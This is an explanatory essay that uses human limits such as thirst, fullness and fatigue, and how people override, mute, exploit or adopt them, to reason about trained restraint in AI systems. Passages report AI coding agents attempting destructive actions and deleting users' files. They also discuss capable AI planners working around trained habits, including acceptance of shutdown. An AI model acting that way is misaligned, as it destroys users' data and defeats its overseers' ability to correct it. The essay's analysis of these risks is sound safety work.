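# Human instinctive limits under deliberate planning, as evidence about restraint in AI systems

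## What the comparison between human instincts and AI restraint claims

Humans inherit bodily and emotional signals that make them stop what they are doing. Fullness ends a meal, tiredness ends a run, breathlessness sends a diver back to the surface, and fear keeps most people away from cliff edges. But people can also plan, and planning has helped them get past many of these limits. They fast, take stimulants, practise holding their breath and jump out of aeroplanes. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) safety treat this as evidence about AI systems, which developers train to hold back from certain actions, such as deleting a user's files or resisting shutdown. The comparison raises the question of whether we should expect an AI system that reasons well to get round its limits too.

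Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that by default we should. Whether the human record supports that answer depends on what "getting round a limit" means, because the phrase covers several different things.

### The parts of a stop signal

A *stop signal* is a felt or internal cue that makes an agent stop or avoid an action. Physiologists describe much of the body's self-regulation as feedback, and *Homeostatic medicine* (2022) lists the standard components: a variable to control, a sensor that monitors it, a comparator that checks the reading against a set value, and effectors that correct it. A stop signal has a similar structure, with a felt cue added. Its parts are a *guarded quantity* (what the signal protects), a sensor, a threshold, the felt cue, and the action that the cue ends or prevents.

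Thirst is a small example. It helps regulate the concentration of the blood, which cells called osmoreceptors sense. If the blood becomes too dilute, water moves into the body's cells and they swell, which in the brain can be fatal. To find the threshold at which thirst begins, Hughes, Mythen and Montgomery (2018), in *The sensitivity of the human thirst response to changes in plasma osmolality*, pooled 12 trials with 167 participants. In nearly all of them, experimenters dripped strong salt solution into a vein for two hours while the participants marked their thirst on a line. Thirst began at about 285 milliosmoles per kilogram, a measure of dissolved particles whose normal range is 275 to 295, and rose linearly with concentration from there. *Inputs to Thirst and Drinking during Water Restriction and Rehydration* (2020) suggests that people have a threshold because, without one, trivial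 deviations would keep them preoccupied with thirst at the expense of everything else they need to do.

When a thirsty person drinks, the thirst fades and the person stops. Anyone who keeps drinking starts to find swallowing unpleasant. The fading thirst and the aversion to swallowing together make up the stop signal for drinking.

Ryan (2018), in *The Neurocircuitry of fluid satiation*, reports that drinking relieves thirst tens of minutes before the water reaches the circulation, too early for a change in the blood to be the cause. Receptors in the mouth, throat and stomach respond to the liquid, and the brain uses their signals to predict how much water is coming. The prediction is usually good, but the brain is easy to fool. Gargling quiets thirst for about 15 minutes in dehydrated people. Strong salt water relieves thirst at first, even though it will worsen dehydration, and the thirst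 returns within an hour. Inflating a balloon in an animal's stomach reduces its drinking. If the water drains out through a surgical opening before the animal can absorb it, many animals keep drinking until they seem tired.

This gap between the cue and the guarded quantity is useful because a signal that depended on a change in the blood would come after the drinker had swallowed far too much. But the gap also makes it possible to plan around the signal, since someone who learns what the cue responds to can change the cue without changing the blood. Even without interference, the signal guards some things better than others. *Post-Exercise Voluntary Drinking Cessation Is Associated with the Normalization of Plasma Osmolality* (2022) describes people who stopped drinking after exercise once their thirst and blood concentration were back to normal, while their bodies were still short of water.

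### Override, muting, exploitation and adoption

*Override* means acting against a stop signal that one still feels. People can override the signal to stop drinking water, but it is hard work. *Of Mice and Men* (Hew-Butler, Smith-Hale and colleagues, 2019) reviews brain-imaging research in which drinking past thirst took about three times the effort of drinking when thirsty. It also describes a trial in which coaches urged kidney patients to drink an extra 1 to 1.5 litres a day. The patients managed about 0.6 litres more than the comparison group.

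Some athletes have gone much further because they held a theory about what their bodies needed. Before the 1980s, according to *Exercise-Induced Hyponatremia* (2022), competitors were usually advised to avoid drinking during a race. For the next twenty years the advice was the opposite, and cases of dangerously diluted blood increased. *Exercise-Associated Hyponatremia* (Hew-Butler, Loi and colleagues, 2017) traces most cases to drinking beyond thirst, often together with a hormone that makes the body retain water during exercise. Two women running marathons for charity died of the condition in 2003. Recommendations to "drink as much as possible" probably contributed to such overdrinking, in which athletes' planning overrode an accurate thirst signal.

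*Muting* changes the signal itself, by drug, training or trick, so that it is no longer a signal to stop. In experiments that Ryan reviews, dehydrated rats drank too much after researchers cut a branch of the vagus nerve, which carries messages from the gut to the brain. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, mentions the attention drug Adderall and hormonal birth control as cases where people altered a part of their inherited design that they disliked. A runner who overrides a signal has to keep up the effort and still gets the warning, whereas someone who has muted it may get no warning.

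In *exploitation*, someone else does the planning, designing products or situations so that a person's stop signal fires late or not at all. Byrnes points out that human taste suited the foods of Africa 100,000 years ago but now operates in a world of ice cream and Coca-Cola. A company that sells a sweet drink gives its customers a reason to drink that is unrelated to the concentration of their blood, so they may keep drinking after their thirst is gone.

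*Adoption*, by contrast, means coming to value a limit, or making it a rule, so that planning protects it. A runner who decides to drink only when thirsty, and then declines the cups volunteers offer, has adopted the limit. Hughes and colleagues raise the possibility of an institutional version, in which hospital staff would give patients suitably balanced fluid until they no longer feel thirsty.

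Not every override is a failure, because even a well-tuned alarm is often false. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Suppose that running away uses 100 calories, that failing to run from a real lion does harm equal to 10,000 calories, and that running gives complete protection. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 in 100. An animal that runs at exactly that level of risk will run from nothing 99 times out of 100, even though its alarm is working properly.

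So a person who can see that the noise came from a goat should ignore the fear, because they have extra information. Frequent false alarms alone don't justify ignoring it. If 2 noises in 100 come from lions, running every time burns 10,000 calories per hundred noises and never running loses 20,000, even though 98 of the alarms were false. Nesse finds the same pattern in medicine. Doctors can often block a cough, a fever or vomiting safely, but occasionally a patient whose cough they suppressed after surgery gets pneumonia.

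### Where the limits come from

Human stop signals are products of natural selection, a process without foresight by which heritable traits become more or less common in a population. It requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants spread faster than others, which Hendrycks (2023) calls differential fitness in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

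Biologists say that selection favours traits that increase *inclusive genetic fitness*, the spread of an organism's genes through its own reproduction and that of its relatives. A trait that leaves its bearer with one fewer child can still spread if it lets a full sister raise three more. Fitness is relative, so a whole species cannot raise its average.

AI systems get their habits differently, through *gradient-based training*, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers, called weights, in small steps. At each step, a computer calculates which slight change to each weight would improve the network's score on some examples or tasks, then makes those changes. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) likens this to selection among patterns already present in the random starting weights, but notes that training differs in having no built-in way to generate new variation on top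 of what it has kept.

*Reinforcement learning* is training by reward. The system tries something, a person or a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. With neural networks, developers usually do this by gradient steps too.

### Habits and aims

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives a clear example of training for restraint. Codex models write and run code on a user's machine, and OpenAI had noticed that they were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across the user's edits. So during reinforcement learning, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for not undoing them.

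Two different assistants could earn that reward. One has a *trained reluctance*, meaning that it has learned a habit of avoiding certain actions as a narrow heuristic rather than as one of its goals. It avoids delete commands and leaves other people's edits alone. The other has *restraint as goal content*, meaning that restraint is one of the goals it plans for, such as keeping the user's data safe.

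In training, the two assistants may behave identically. They behave differently when a task can be done in a way the habit doesn't cover. Suppose the disk is full and the assistant has to save a large result. The assistant with the habit won't delete the old files, but it may write the new result over one of them, since that involves no delete command. The assistant with the aim sees that overwriting would also lose the data, so it looks for space elsewhere or asks. A better planner finds more ways to do a task, which makes the habit easier to get around but gives an assistant with the aim more ways to keep the data intact.

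Neither kind of restraint protects against simple mistakes. In July 2026 Simon Willison (2026) published an explanation by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux of reports that a later model, GPT-5.6, had deleted users' files. According to Sottiaux, the model had most often tried to redirect the setting that points to the user's home directory, to create a temporary folder, and had then deleted the home directory by mistake. If that account is right, the model didn't detect the danger, so it had no stop signal to override. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data, but this is hard to interpret because a firmer habit, a better aim or greater competence could each produce that result.

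The aim can concern the assistant's own conduct ("I do not destroy the user's data") or the state of the world ("The user's data survives"). An assistant that pursued the second aim hard enough might lock users out of their own folders. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a related choice in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the AI company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They list a few hard constraints, which restrict what Claude does and "are not broader goals". Claude must never help with a biological attack, for example, but the constraint does not direct it to prevent such attacks. They accept that this gives bad results in some cases, for the sake of predictability. They also explain their reasons in the hope that the model will agree with them, which is an attempt at adoption. The explanation does not settle whether training produces agreement or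 only the habit of restraint.

### Two comparisons that need separate evidence

People who argue from human instinct to AI restraint often conflate two comparisons. The *training comparison* is between evolution and AI training. Selection for genetic fitness produced people who do not aim at genetic fitness, so training for good behaviour might produce systems that do not aim at good behaviour. The *planner comparison* is between a person with inherited signals and an AI system with trained habits. It concerns what a capable planner does with limits it already has, however it acquired them.

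Critics of the evolution analogy mostly object to comparing evolution with AI training. Even Carlsmith (2023), who uses the analogy as a loose prompt to intuition in *Scheming AIs*, warns that evolution selects genomes that build brains that learn values, not the values themselves. Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the program code that developers write, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run. On this view, evolution corresponds at most to an automated search over a few of the program's settings.

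Byrnes's own replacement story shows how the planner comparison can survive that objection. In it, a designer called Ev deliberately chooses the human drives, leaves people alone for 100,000 years, and returns to find them taking drugs to change those drives. People still alter their own limits in this story, even though evolution plays no part in it.

The planner comparison applies only if training has left the AI system with a restraint that is separate from its aims, and no fact about hunger or fear can establish that it has. The human cases are relevant to what happens after that, because they show which instinctive signals people overrode, how and why they did so, and which ones they chose to defend.

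Human instinctive limits also differ from the AI case in whose interests they serve. Most human stop signals protect something the person already wants. A marathon runner who learns how overdrinking kills has good reason to go back to drinking by thirst. When developers train an AI system to accept shutdown, the limit protects something the developers want. Learning the limit's purpose gives the system a reason to keep it only if the system wants the same thing.

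## Satiety: overeating, fasting and appetite drugs

Fullness helps maintain energy balance, the match between the energy people take in and the energy they use. Most people want this balance, since they would like to eat enough without gaining much weight, but fullness fails to maintain it often enough that we can see how people respond.

### What makes a person feel full

The earliest satiety cue comes from food stretching the stomach wall, which activates vagus nerve endings in the muscle. *The gut–brain axis in appetite, satiety, food intake, and eating behavior* describes experiments in which people ate less when a balloon in their stomach held 400 to 800 millilitres of water, and the fuller the balloon, the less they ate. The balloon supplied no energy, so this part of the signal depends on volume.

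A second cue comes from nutrients in the intestine. According to *Gut sensing of food ingredients and interoception-mediated regulation of feeding*, an inflated balloon alone makes people feel full but not satisfied. When experimenters also infused carbohydrate or fat into the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, people felt the contentment that follows a meal. The infusion alone didn't produce that feeling. Timing also matters, because by the time people feel full and stop eating, as much as 40% of the food may already have moved beyond the duodenum.

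*Proteins and Peptides from Food Sources with Effect on Satiety* lists several hormones that promote fullness, including cholecystokinin (CCK) and glucagon-like peptide 1 (GLP-1). Cells in the upper intestine release CCK when protein arrives. CCK slows the emptying of the stomach, which keeps the stomach wall stretched for longer. Stretching can also raise GLP-1. In experiments reviewed in *Comparing the anorexigenic effects and mechanisms of gut-derived GLP-1*, researchers gave animals a fizzy pectin solution that set into a bubble-filled gel in the stomach. GLP-1 in the blood rose and the animals ate less, but the effect on eating was much weaker if the researchers had first blocked the GLP-1 receptor.

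Leptin works over weeks and months. Fat tissue releases it roughly in proportion to the amount of fat, and the brain uses it to gauge the body's reserves. When someone loses fat, leptin falls and hunger grows. High leptin does less to curb eating than low leptin does to increase it. People with obesity usually have plenty of leptin already, and injecting more does little for most of them.

People also tire of the food they are eating while still wanting other foods, which is called *sensory-specific satiety*. This is why people who can't face more stew still have room for pudding. *Sensory specific satiety* cites a study in which people ate 60% more when a meal had four courses than when it had one. The effect appears even in patients with amnesia who don't remember what they have just eaten, so it can't depend on keeping track of it. It probably helps people eat a mixed diet, but it also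 leads them to eat for longer when a meal is varied.

People often decide how much to eat before any of these cues arrives, so ordinary eating is already partly planned. *Effects of meal variety on expected satiation* reports that such planning is common and that how filling people expect a food to be is a good predictor of the portion they choose. That expectation varies up to sixfold between foods and grows with experience of eating a food until full.

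### Foods that delay fullness

Satiety responds to the volume of food, the time spent eating and the sameness of flavour, so it comes late when food packs more energy into less volume, is eaten quickly and keeps changing in flavour. Many industrial foods have some of these properties. Nutrition researchers call a food *ultra-processed* if it consists mostly of extracts and refined ingredients, usually with additives that home cooks don't use. Packaged snacks, many breakfast cereals and most ready meals are ultra-processed.

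*Ultra-processed diets cause excess calorie intake and weight gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) describes the first randomised trial of an ultra-processed diet. Ten men and ten women lived on a hospital ward at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 28 days. Each ate ultra-processed food for two weeks and unprocessed food for two weeks, in random order. The researchers served about twice as much as each person needed, matched the two menus for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and told participants to eat as much or as little as they wanted.

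Participants ate 508 kilocalories more a day on the ultra-processed diet than on the other diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the other. They rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so better taste doesn't seem to explain the extra eating.

The gap varied during the study. Intake on the ultra-processed diet fell by about 25 kilocalories each day, but the gap was still 459 kilocalories in the second week. Participants also spent one day a week in a sealed chamber for metabolic measurements, with its own set menu, and on those days they ate about the same amount on both diets.

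The UPDATE trial, which Dicken, Jassil and colleagues (2025) report in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight*, made the comparison outside the ward. The participants were 55 London hospital staff with overweight or obesity, nine in ten of them women, who usually got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. The researchers delivered all their food for eight weeks on each diet, and both diets followed the UK's official healthy-eating guide.

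This time people lost weight on both diets, 2.06% of body weight on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one, so ultra-processed food doesn't always lead to weight gain. When the researchers chose ready meals and cereals that met the guidelines, people did slightly better than on their usual diet, though not as well as on home-style cooking. Taste may explain part of the remaining difference. Participants rated the flavour of the minimally processed food lower, and all ten people who dropped out partway through a diet were on the minimally processed one.

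Energy density may be one factor that delays fullness. Hall and colleagues matched their menus for calories per gram only by counting the drinks, in which they had dissolved extra fibre. Drinks do little to fill people up, and without them the ultra-processed meals had about 85% more calories per gram. Half a kilogram of solid food held about 980 kilocalories on the ultra-processed menu and about 530 on the unprocessed one, but stretch sensors would respond to both in much the same way.

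Eating speed is another. The participants ate about 7 grams a minute faster on the ultra-processed diet, perhaps because the food was softer. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* (Forde, Heuven and colleagues, 2025) tested speed while keeping processing constant. Its 41 Dutch participants spent two weeks on each of two diets, both about 95% ultra-processed and equal in energy density. One diet consisted of foods with textures that take longer to eat, and people ate 369 kilocalories a day less on it. It also contained less fat, but correcting for this still left a difference of about 310 kilocalories.

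The appetite ratings in this trial help to show whether participants' extra eating exploited their sense of fullness or overrode it. Participants reported nearly the same hunger and fullness before and after meals on both diets, with differences of at most 5 points on a 100-point scale. If they had overridden their fullness to eat the extra food, they should have felt fuller after the fast meals. Instead, they seem to have stopped at their usual level of fullness after eating more calories.

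A third possibility is that processing itself causes overeating, apart from its effects on energy density and eating speed. A second NIH trial bears on this, though only interim results are available. Kevin Hall told the consumer group CSPI that people ate about 1,000 kilocalories a day more on an ultra-processed diet that was energy-dense and rich in "hyperpalatable" foods, which are high in combinations such as fat and sugar or fat and salt. They did not overeat on an ultra-processed diet that was low in both energy density and hyperpalatable foods, even though it still contained plenty of dyes, preservatives and emulsifiers. The 1,000-kilocalorie figure is based on 18 participants, according to Fortune (2025).

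In a June 2026 review in *Science*, three nutrition researchers, including Forde, concluded that five trials of ultraprocessed food give only weak evidence that processing affects weight beyond the effects of known factors such as soft texture, calorie density and low fibre, according to the University of Liverpool's *Experts highlight limits of evidence from ultraprocessed food trials* (2026).

Others think this understates the harm from processing itself. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Perspective piece on ultra-processed foods*, Jules Griffin of the University of Aberdeen points out that large observational studies still link these foods to heart disease and early death after correcting for sugar, salt, saturated fat and fibre. *Even when calories and nutrients match* (Dolan, 2026) describes a trial that offers some experimental support, in which an ultra-processed meal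 raised insulin more than a whole-food meal with nearly identical nutrients.

Both sides may be right, because they are partly arguing about different outcomes. Processing could harm health in ways unrelated to appetite. For overeating, the evidence is better for energy density and eating speed, since changing them changes how much people eat even when the food stays ultra-processed. But no trial has lasted longer than eight weeks per diet, and people might adjust over years. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?*, a reanalysis of meals from the first NIH trial, argues that people already show some sensitivity to calories when meals are rich in energy.

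The trials can't show whether food companies set out to delay fullness. Some techniques look deliberate. *Does food marketing need to make us fat?* describes how marketers have explored ways to make food seem more varied, such as by changing the condiments or offering an illusory choice, and variety delays sensory-specific satiety. But a company could arrive at the same products just by watching what sells. Soft, dense food is cheap to make and keeps well, and customers who fill up slowly buy more of it. In the first NIH trial, ingredients for 2,000 kilocalories a day cost $106 a week for the ultra-processed menu and $151 for the other menu.

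### Fasts and hunger strikes

Hunger signals a person who is fasting to eat, but people routinely override it. Muslims who keep Ramadan take no food or water between dawn and sunset for a month, and Jews who keep Yom Kippur fast for about 25 hours. Both traditions limit the fast. Islamic law excuses people who are ill or travelling, and Jewish law requires a person to eat if fasting would endanger their life. Believers who fast therefore ignore hunger but follow rules that prevent much of the harm hunger helps prevent.

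A hunger strike has no such bound, because the threat works only if the striker is prepared to die. In 1981, ten Irish republican prisoners in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland starved to death after 46 to 73 days without food, in a campaign for the status of political prisoners. Doctors who attend hunger strikers report that hunger pangs commonly fade after the first few days, even as the danger grows. Hunger strikers know what starvation does without having to feel hungry. The men in the Maze understood why people need to eat, but political status mattered more to them than staying alive.

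Overriding hunger to lose weight is harder to sustain than a religious fast, which ends on a known date with a shared meal. Hall studied contestants on the American television show *The Biggest Loser*, who cut their food intake by about 65%, exercised for three or more hours a day and competed for a $250,000 prize. After 30 weeks they had lost 130 pounds (59 kilograms) on average, but six years later they had regained about two-thirds of it. Hall explains that as people lose weight, their bodies burn less energy and their appetite grows, so dieters have to keep overriding hunger as it gets stronger.

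Anorexia nervosa is an illness, and it would be wrong to count it as evidence that planning can override hunger, although it can look that way from the outside. People who have it typically feel an intense fear of gaining weight, and starvation itself can entrench the thinking that keeps them from eating. Many cannot simply decide to eat more and need treatment to recover.

### Drugs that strengthen fullness

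Semaglutide, which Novo Nordisk sells for weight loss as Wegovy, imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Tirzepatide, which Eli Lilly sells as Zepbound, imitates GLP-1 and a second gut hormone, GIP. The body breaks down its own GLP-1 within minutes, but a dose of either drug lasts for days, so patients can inject it once a week.

Much of the drugs' effect on appetite seems to come from the brain directly. They probably don't make the stomach's stretch sensors more sensitive. *Novel neural pathways targeted by GLP-1R agonists and bariatric surgery* describes nerve cells in mice that carry the GLP-1 receptor and respond to stretch but not to exendin-4, another compound that imitates GLP-1.

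STEP 1, a trial published in 2021, gave 1,961 adults with overweight or obesity either semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks, along with advice on diet and exercise. The semaglutide group lost an average of 14.9% of their body weight, and the placebo group lost 2.4%. Both groups got the advice, so the difference is a fair measure of what the drug added to people's own efforts to lose weight.

The SURMOUNT-5 trial compared tirzepatide and semaglutide directly. The American College of Cardiology's *SURMOUNT-5* (2025) reports that researchers assigned 751 adults with obesity, or with a slightly lower weight and complications, to the highest dose they could tolerate of one drug or the other. After 72 weeks, the tirzepatide group had lost 20.2% of their weight and the semaglutide group 13.7%. TCTMD's *Tirzepatide Tops Semaglutide for Weight Loss* gives the losses as 22.8 and 15.0 kilograms. Weill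 Cornell Medicine's *Head-to-Head Trial Compares Weight Loss Drugs* notes that Eli Lilly took part in the trial, so the company had an interest in the result.

These drugs strengthen the feeling of fullness, so that it comes sooner and lasts longer, but they don't make it more accurate. Someone on semaglutide feels full earlier regardless of their fat reserves, which would be dangerous for a person who already eats too little. For people who normally feel full too late, though, even this crude shift helps a good deal.

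Many Americans think appetite drugs are worth paying for. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) found that 11% of US adults were taking a GLP-1 drug for weight loss in mid-2026, up from 3% in 2024, and that 15% had taken one at some point. Of those who had switched from a brand-name drug to a cheaper version mixed by a pharmacy, 53% gave cost or insurance as the main reason.

Gallup also estimates that obesity among US adults fell from a peak of 39.9% in 2022 to 36.8% in 2026. People report their own height and weight in these surveys and tend to err in their own favor, but they presumably did so in 2022 as well. CBS News reported that the federal health survey put obesity at around 40% in 2024, the first time in over a decade that its figure had not risen.

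The drugs could account for the whole fall in Gallup's figures. Obesity means a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 30 or more. Someone who starts at 34 and loses 13.7% of their weight ends at 29.3. If about 28% of current users had dropped below 30 in this way, that would explain the full fall of 3.1 percentage points. The calculation doesn't show that they did, and Gallup's surveys can't rule out other causes.

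Some companies profit when people feel full later, others profit by making them feel full sooner, and many people are probably customers of both. People who could in principle treat fullness as a nuisance are spending money and putting up with nausea to have more of it, because it serves something they want. In terms of the planner comparison, these people used their ability to alter a limit to strengthen it.

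The injections that strengthen fullness also mute hunger, which protects against eating too little. Appetite grows as people lose weight because the body is defending its reserves, and users of these drugs want to suppress that defence. They strengthen one signal and weaken the other because they want to weigh less, not because they respect the body's signals in general. A planner with other aims could use the same knowledge to weaken fullness.

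The reinforcement also lasts only as long as the treatment. *Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (2026) pooled trials and observational studies of people who had stopped taking weight-loss drugs. Across 37 studies and 9,341 adults, they regained about 0.4 kilograms a month, according to epocrates' *Weight often rebounds after stopping weight-loss meds* (2026). Measures of heart and metabolic health were projected to return to their starting point within 1.4 years, according to the University of Oxford (2026), whose researchers did the review. The average follow-up was only 32 weeks, according to Healthcare in Europe. The review also included older drugs that work differently from GLP-1 drugs, but HealthDay (2026) reports that a later review of 48 studies on GLP-1 drugs alone found the same rebound.

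People who stopped taking an appetite drug regained about 0.3 kilograms a month more than people who finished a diet and exercise programme, regardless of how much weight they had lost. Perhaps some people who lost weight by changing their habits kept a few of the new ones. The drug works without requiring new habits, and when it wears off, the person's earlier appetite returns while the same food is still available.

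## Fatigue: endurance racing, stimulants and rest rules

Fatigue hinders people from doing things they badly want to do, such as winning a race or finishing a delivery, so athletes and workers have put a lot of ingenuity into overcoming it. How far they can succeed depends on what fatigue is, which researchers still disagree about.

### Four accounts of why people stop

The simplest account of fatigue is that the muscles fail. During hard exercise, acid and phosphate build up in the muscle fibres, and the fibres contract less forcefully. Eventually the legs can't produce the power the task needs, and the runner has to stop.

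The South African physiologist Tim Noakes proposed instead that the brain ends the effort early. *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little* explains that, in his model, the brain unconsciously adjusts how hard the body works by limiting how much muscle it recruits. This is meant to prevent serious damage, for example to a heart muscle that is short of blood. Under this model, a runner can't simply decide to carry on into danger.

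Samuele Marcora's psychobiological model attributes stopping to a conscious decision, not to an unconscious mechanism that protects the body. According to *Non-conscious visual cues related to affect and action alter perception of effort*, the model holds that people stop when the task seems to need more effort than they are willing to give, or when it feels so hard that continuing seems impossible. Anything that changes how hard the exercise feels, or how much the goal is worth, should therefore change endurance, even if the body's capacity stays the same.

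The psychologist Robert Kurzban and his colleagues base their account of mental fatigue on the fact that a person can do only a few demanding mental tasks at once, so working on one means giving up the benefits of others. *When do we experience effort?*, which rejects this view, quotes their description of effort as an experienced measurement of "the opportunity cost" of continuing. On this account, algebra feels like more effort to a tired student because something else now looks like a better use of the student's mind, not because the student has run out of anything.

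*When fatiguing cycling muscles complain, the brain insightfully responds!* (Amann and Dempsey) describes a result that the muscle account has trouble explaining. People contracted a calf muscle until they could no longer continue, but the muscle carried on with the task when researchers stimulated its nerve electrically. Racers also tend to speed up near the finish, which they couldn't do if their muscles had already failed.

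Marcora's model gets its best support from experiments that change how exercise feels. In 2009 he had 16 people cycle to exhaustion after either 90 minutes of a demanding computer task or 90 minutes of documentaries. They lasted 640 seconds on average after the task and 754 after the documentaries. *Mental Fatigue Effects on the Produced Perception of Effort* reports that neither this experiment nor several later ones found changes in the heart, lungs, muscles or blood sugar to explain the shorter times, but the exercise did feel harder. In another experiment, 13 people cycled about three minutes longer when a screen flashed happy faces than when it flashed sad ones, both too briefly to notice.

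These results are hard to explain on the muscle account, but they don't refute Noakes, since an unconscious governor might also respond to mood and mental tiredness. *A Monetary Reward Alters Pacing but Not Performance in Competitive Cyclists* found that a cash prize changed how riders spread their effort without improving the result. This doesn't settle the matter either, because Marcora's model predicts an improvement only if the riders weren't already fully willing to try, and competitive cyclists may have been.

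Rewards seem to matter for mental fatigue. Jesper Hopstaken and colleagues tired people with two hours of a memory task, then gave them a better reason to do well, and their performance recovered. This recovery fits Kurzban's account better than the idea that the brain had used up some fuel. It is less clear how his account explains Marcora's cyclists, whose alternatives to cycling were presumably the same after the computer task as after the films.

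### Cyclists without muscle feedback

Markus Amann and colleagues studied the role of the nerves that carry information from working muscle to the brain. They had found that cyclists rode 5 kilometres fastest when breathing pure oxygen and slowest at simulated altitude, yet finished with the same leg fatigue each time. Perhaps the brain used feedback from the legs to choose a pace that kept fatigue below some threshold. If so, blocking the feedback should make cyclists ride too hard.

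Their first attempt used a local anaesthetic, which also weakened the commands travelling down to the legs, so the riders were slower. In their second, *Opioid-mediated muscle afferents inhibit central motor drive and limit peripheral muscle fatigue* (2009), Amann, Proctor and colleagues injected the opioid fentanyl into the fluid around the lower spinal cord, which blocked part of the feedback but left leg strength unchanged. Eight cyclists each rode three 5-kilometre time trials, one with fentanyl, one with a placebo injection of salt water and one with no injection. Neither the riders nor the experimenters knew which injection contained fentanyl.

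With fentanyl, the riders set off too fast. Compared with the placebo ride, electrical activity in their thigh muscles was 12% higher over the first half and their power was 6% higher. Their power was 11% lower over the second half, and they finished in about the same time. To measure fatigue, the researchers stimulated the nerve to the thigh before and after each ride and recorded how strongly the muscle twitched. The twitch weakened by 46% after the fentanyl ride and by 33% after the placebo ride. According to Amann and Dempsey, the riders also had trouble walking afterwards.

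So the riders who had lost part of their stop signal got no faster and did themselves more harm. Muting the signal gave them less information about the state of their legs without making their legs any stronger. Divers who mute the urge to breathe run a similar risk.

But the drug probably did more than remove a warning. The same nerves help to increase breathing and blood flow during exercise, and the riders' blood carried less oxygen after fentanyl (89% saturation, against 94%), which may have caused some of the extra fatigue. This would also help to explain a result in *Is the End-Exercise Potentiated-Twitch Decrement a Regulated Variable?*, a review of muscle fatigue. When seven men had to hold a fixed workload at 80% of their peak power, blocking the feedback cut their time to exhaustion from 8.7 minutes to 6.8. If the feedback only made people stop, the men should have lasted longer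 without it.

It's doubtful that the brain enforces a fixed threshold of muscle fatigue. *No Critical Peripheral Fatigue Threshold during Intermittent Isometric Time to Task Failure* found none in repeated contractions of the muscles that straighten the knee. *Task Failure during Exercise to Exhaustion in Normoxia and Hypoxia* attributes the end of exercise to the brain's reduced activation of muscle, but concludes that feedback from the muscles isn't what limits performance. Amann's experiment is good evidence that this feedback helps riders choose a sensible pace, which it could do without a fixed threshold.

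### Racing a doctored opponent

If the brain stops people early, they should still have some reserve when they finish. Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Deception on Exercise Performance*, looked for this reserve by lying to nine trained male cyclists. After a practice ride, each man rode 4,000 metres as fast as he could to set a baseline. He then raced the same distance twice against an on-screen rider that he was told reproduced his baseline ride. This was true in one race, but in the other the researchers had secretly raised the rider's power by 2%.

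The men averaged 361.6 seconds at baseline, 358.9 against the honest opponent and 355.4 against the doctored one. Most stayed slightly ahead of the doctored opponent, even though it was faster than they had ever been in the laboratory. The extra power seems to have come from anaerobic energy, which muscle can release without oxygen but only in limited amounts. The riders used more of it late in the race.

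Unlike Amann's riders, these men felt more discomfort when they rode faster. On a scale from 6 to 20, they rated their effort at 18.2 after the baseline ride and 19.6 after the deception ride. They overrode a stronger signal than usual, apparently because they believed they had already ridden at that pace and could do it again.

The men never raced an opponent they knew was 2% faster, so Stone and colleagues couldn't rule out that a faster opponent would have helped without the deception. *Deception has no acute or residual effect on cycling time trial performance* suggests that it might have. Its riders also went faster with an opponent on the screen, but deceiving them about the opponent didn't make them any faster, and it made them feel worse and the effort feel harder. The riders had a reserve at the end of what they had taken to be a maximal effort, but it is unclear whether they needed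 a false belief to reach it.

The reserve is also small. The deceived riders gained about six seconds in six minutes, though that matters a great deal in a race. When a follow-up experiment raised the opponent's power by 5%, the riders did no better than at baseline. Stone and colleagues also describe cyclists who had twice seen their speed overstated by 5%. When they later saw their true speed, they tried to match the false figures and slowed badly over the last third of a 20-kilometre ride.

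Nesse's reasoning about false alarms helps explain why a body keeps such a margin. Finishing with a little in reserve slows a racer by a few seconds, whereas going too far can leave them unable to use their legs. A racer with a rested body, a known finish line and medical help nearby can reasonably use some of the margin, much as someone who has seen the goat can ignore the fear of a lion.

### Tom Simpson on Mont Ventoux

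The British cyclist Tom Simpson pushed himself beyond his body's safety margin. On 13 July 1967, during the Tour de France, he was climbing Mont Ventoux in Provence in temperatures above 100 degrees Fahrenheit (38°C). He had had stomach trouble for several days and had taken amphetamine and brandy. About a kilometre from the summit, he began to zigzag across the road and fell off his bike. His mechanic told him that his Tour was over, but Simpson wanted to go on, so his team put him back on the bike. He rode a few hundred metres further, collapsed again and died.

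The autopsy report, quoted in The Independent's *Cycling*, attributed his death to heart failure from exhaustion, to which the heat, the workload and the drugs may all have contributed. It found that the amphetamine alone could not have killed him, but that "it could have led him to go beyond the limit of his strength".

Simpson had planned for the moment when he would want to stop. Before the race he put down a deposit on an expensive Mercedes so that he would have "something to aim at" while he struggled in the mountains. In Marcora's terms, he had raised the value of the goal in advance. The heat was more dangerous because the rules barred riders from taking water from their team cars and because, The Independent reports, riders generally thought dehydration was good for them.

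Refusing to stop after a fall looks like overriding the body's signal to stop, but the amphetamine may also have weakened that signal. *Psychiatric medication and physical performance parameters* reviews evidence that athletes on stimulants can exercise to a higher body temperature without feeling hotter or more strained. One study it covers found that performance improved in the heat but not in mild conditions. *ADHD Prescription Medications and Their Effect on Athletic Performance* found that core temperature rose in all three studies that tracked it, two of the antidepressant bupropion and one of the stimulant methylphenidate.

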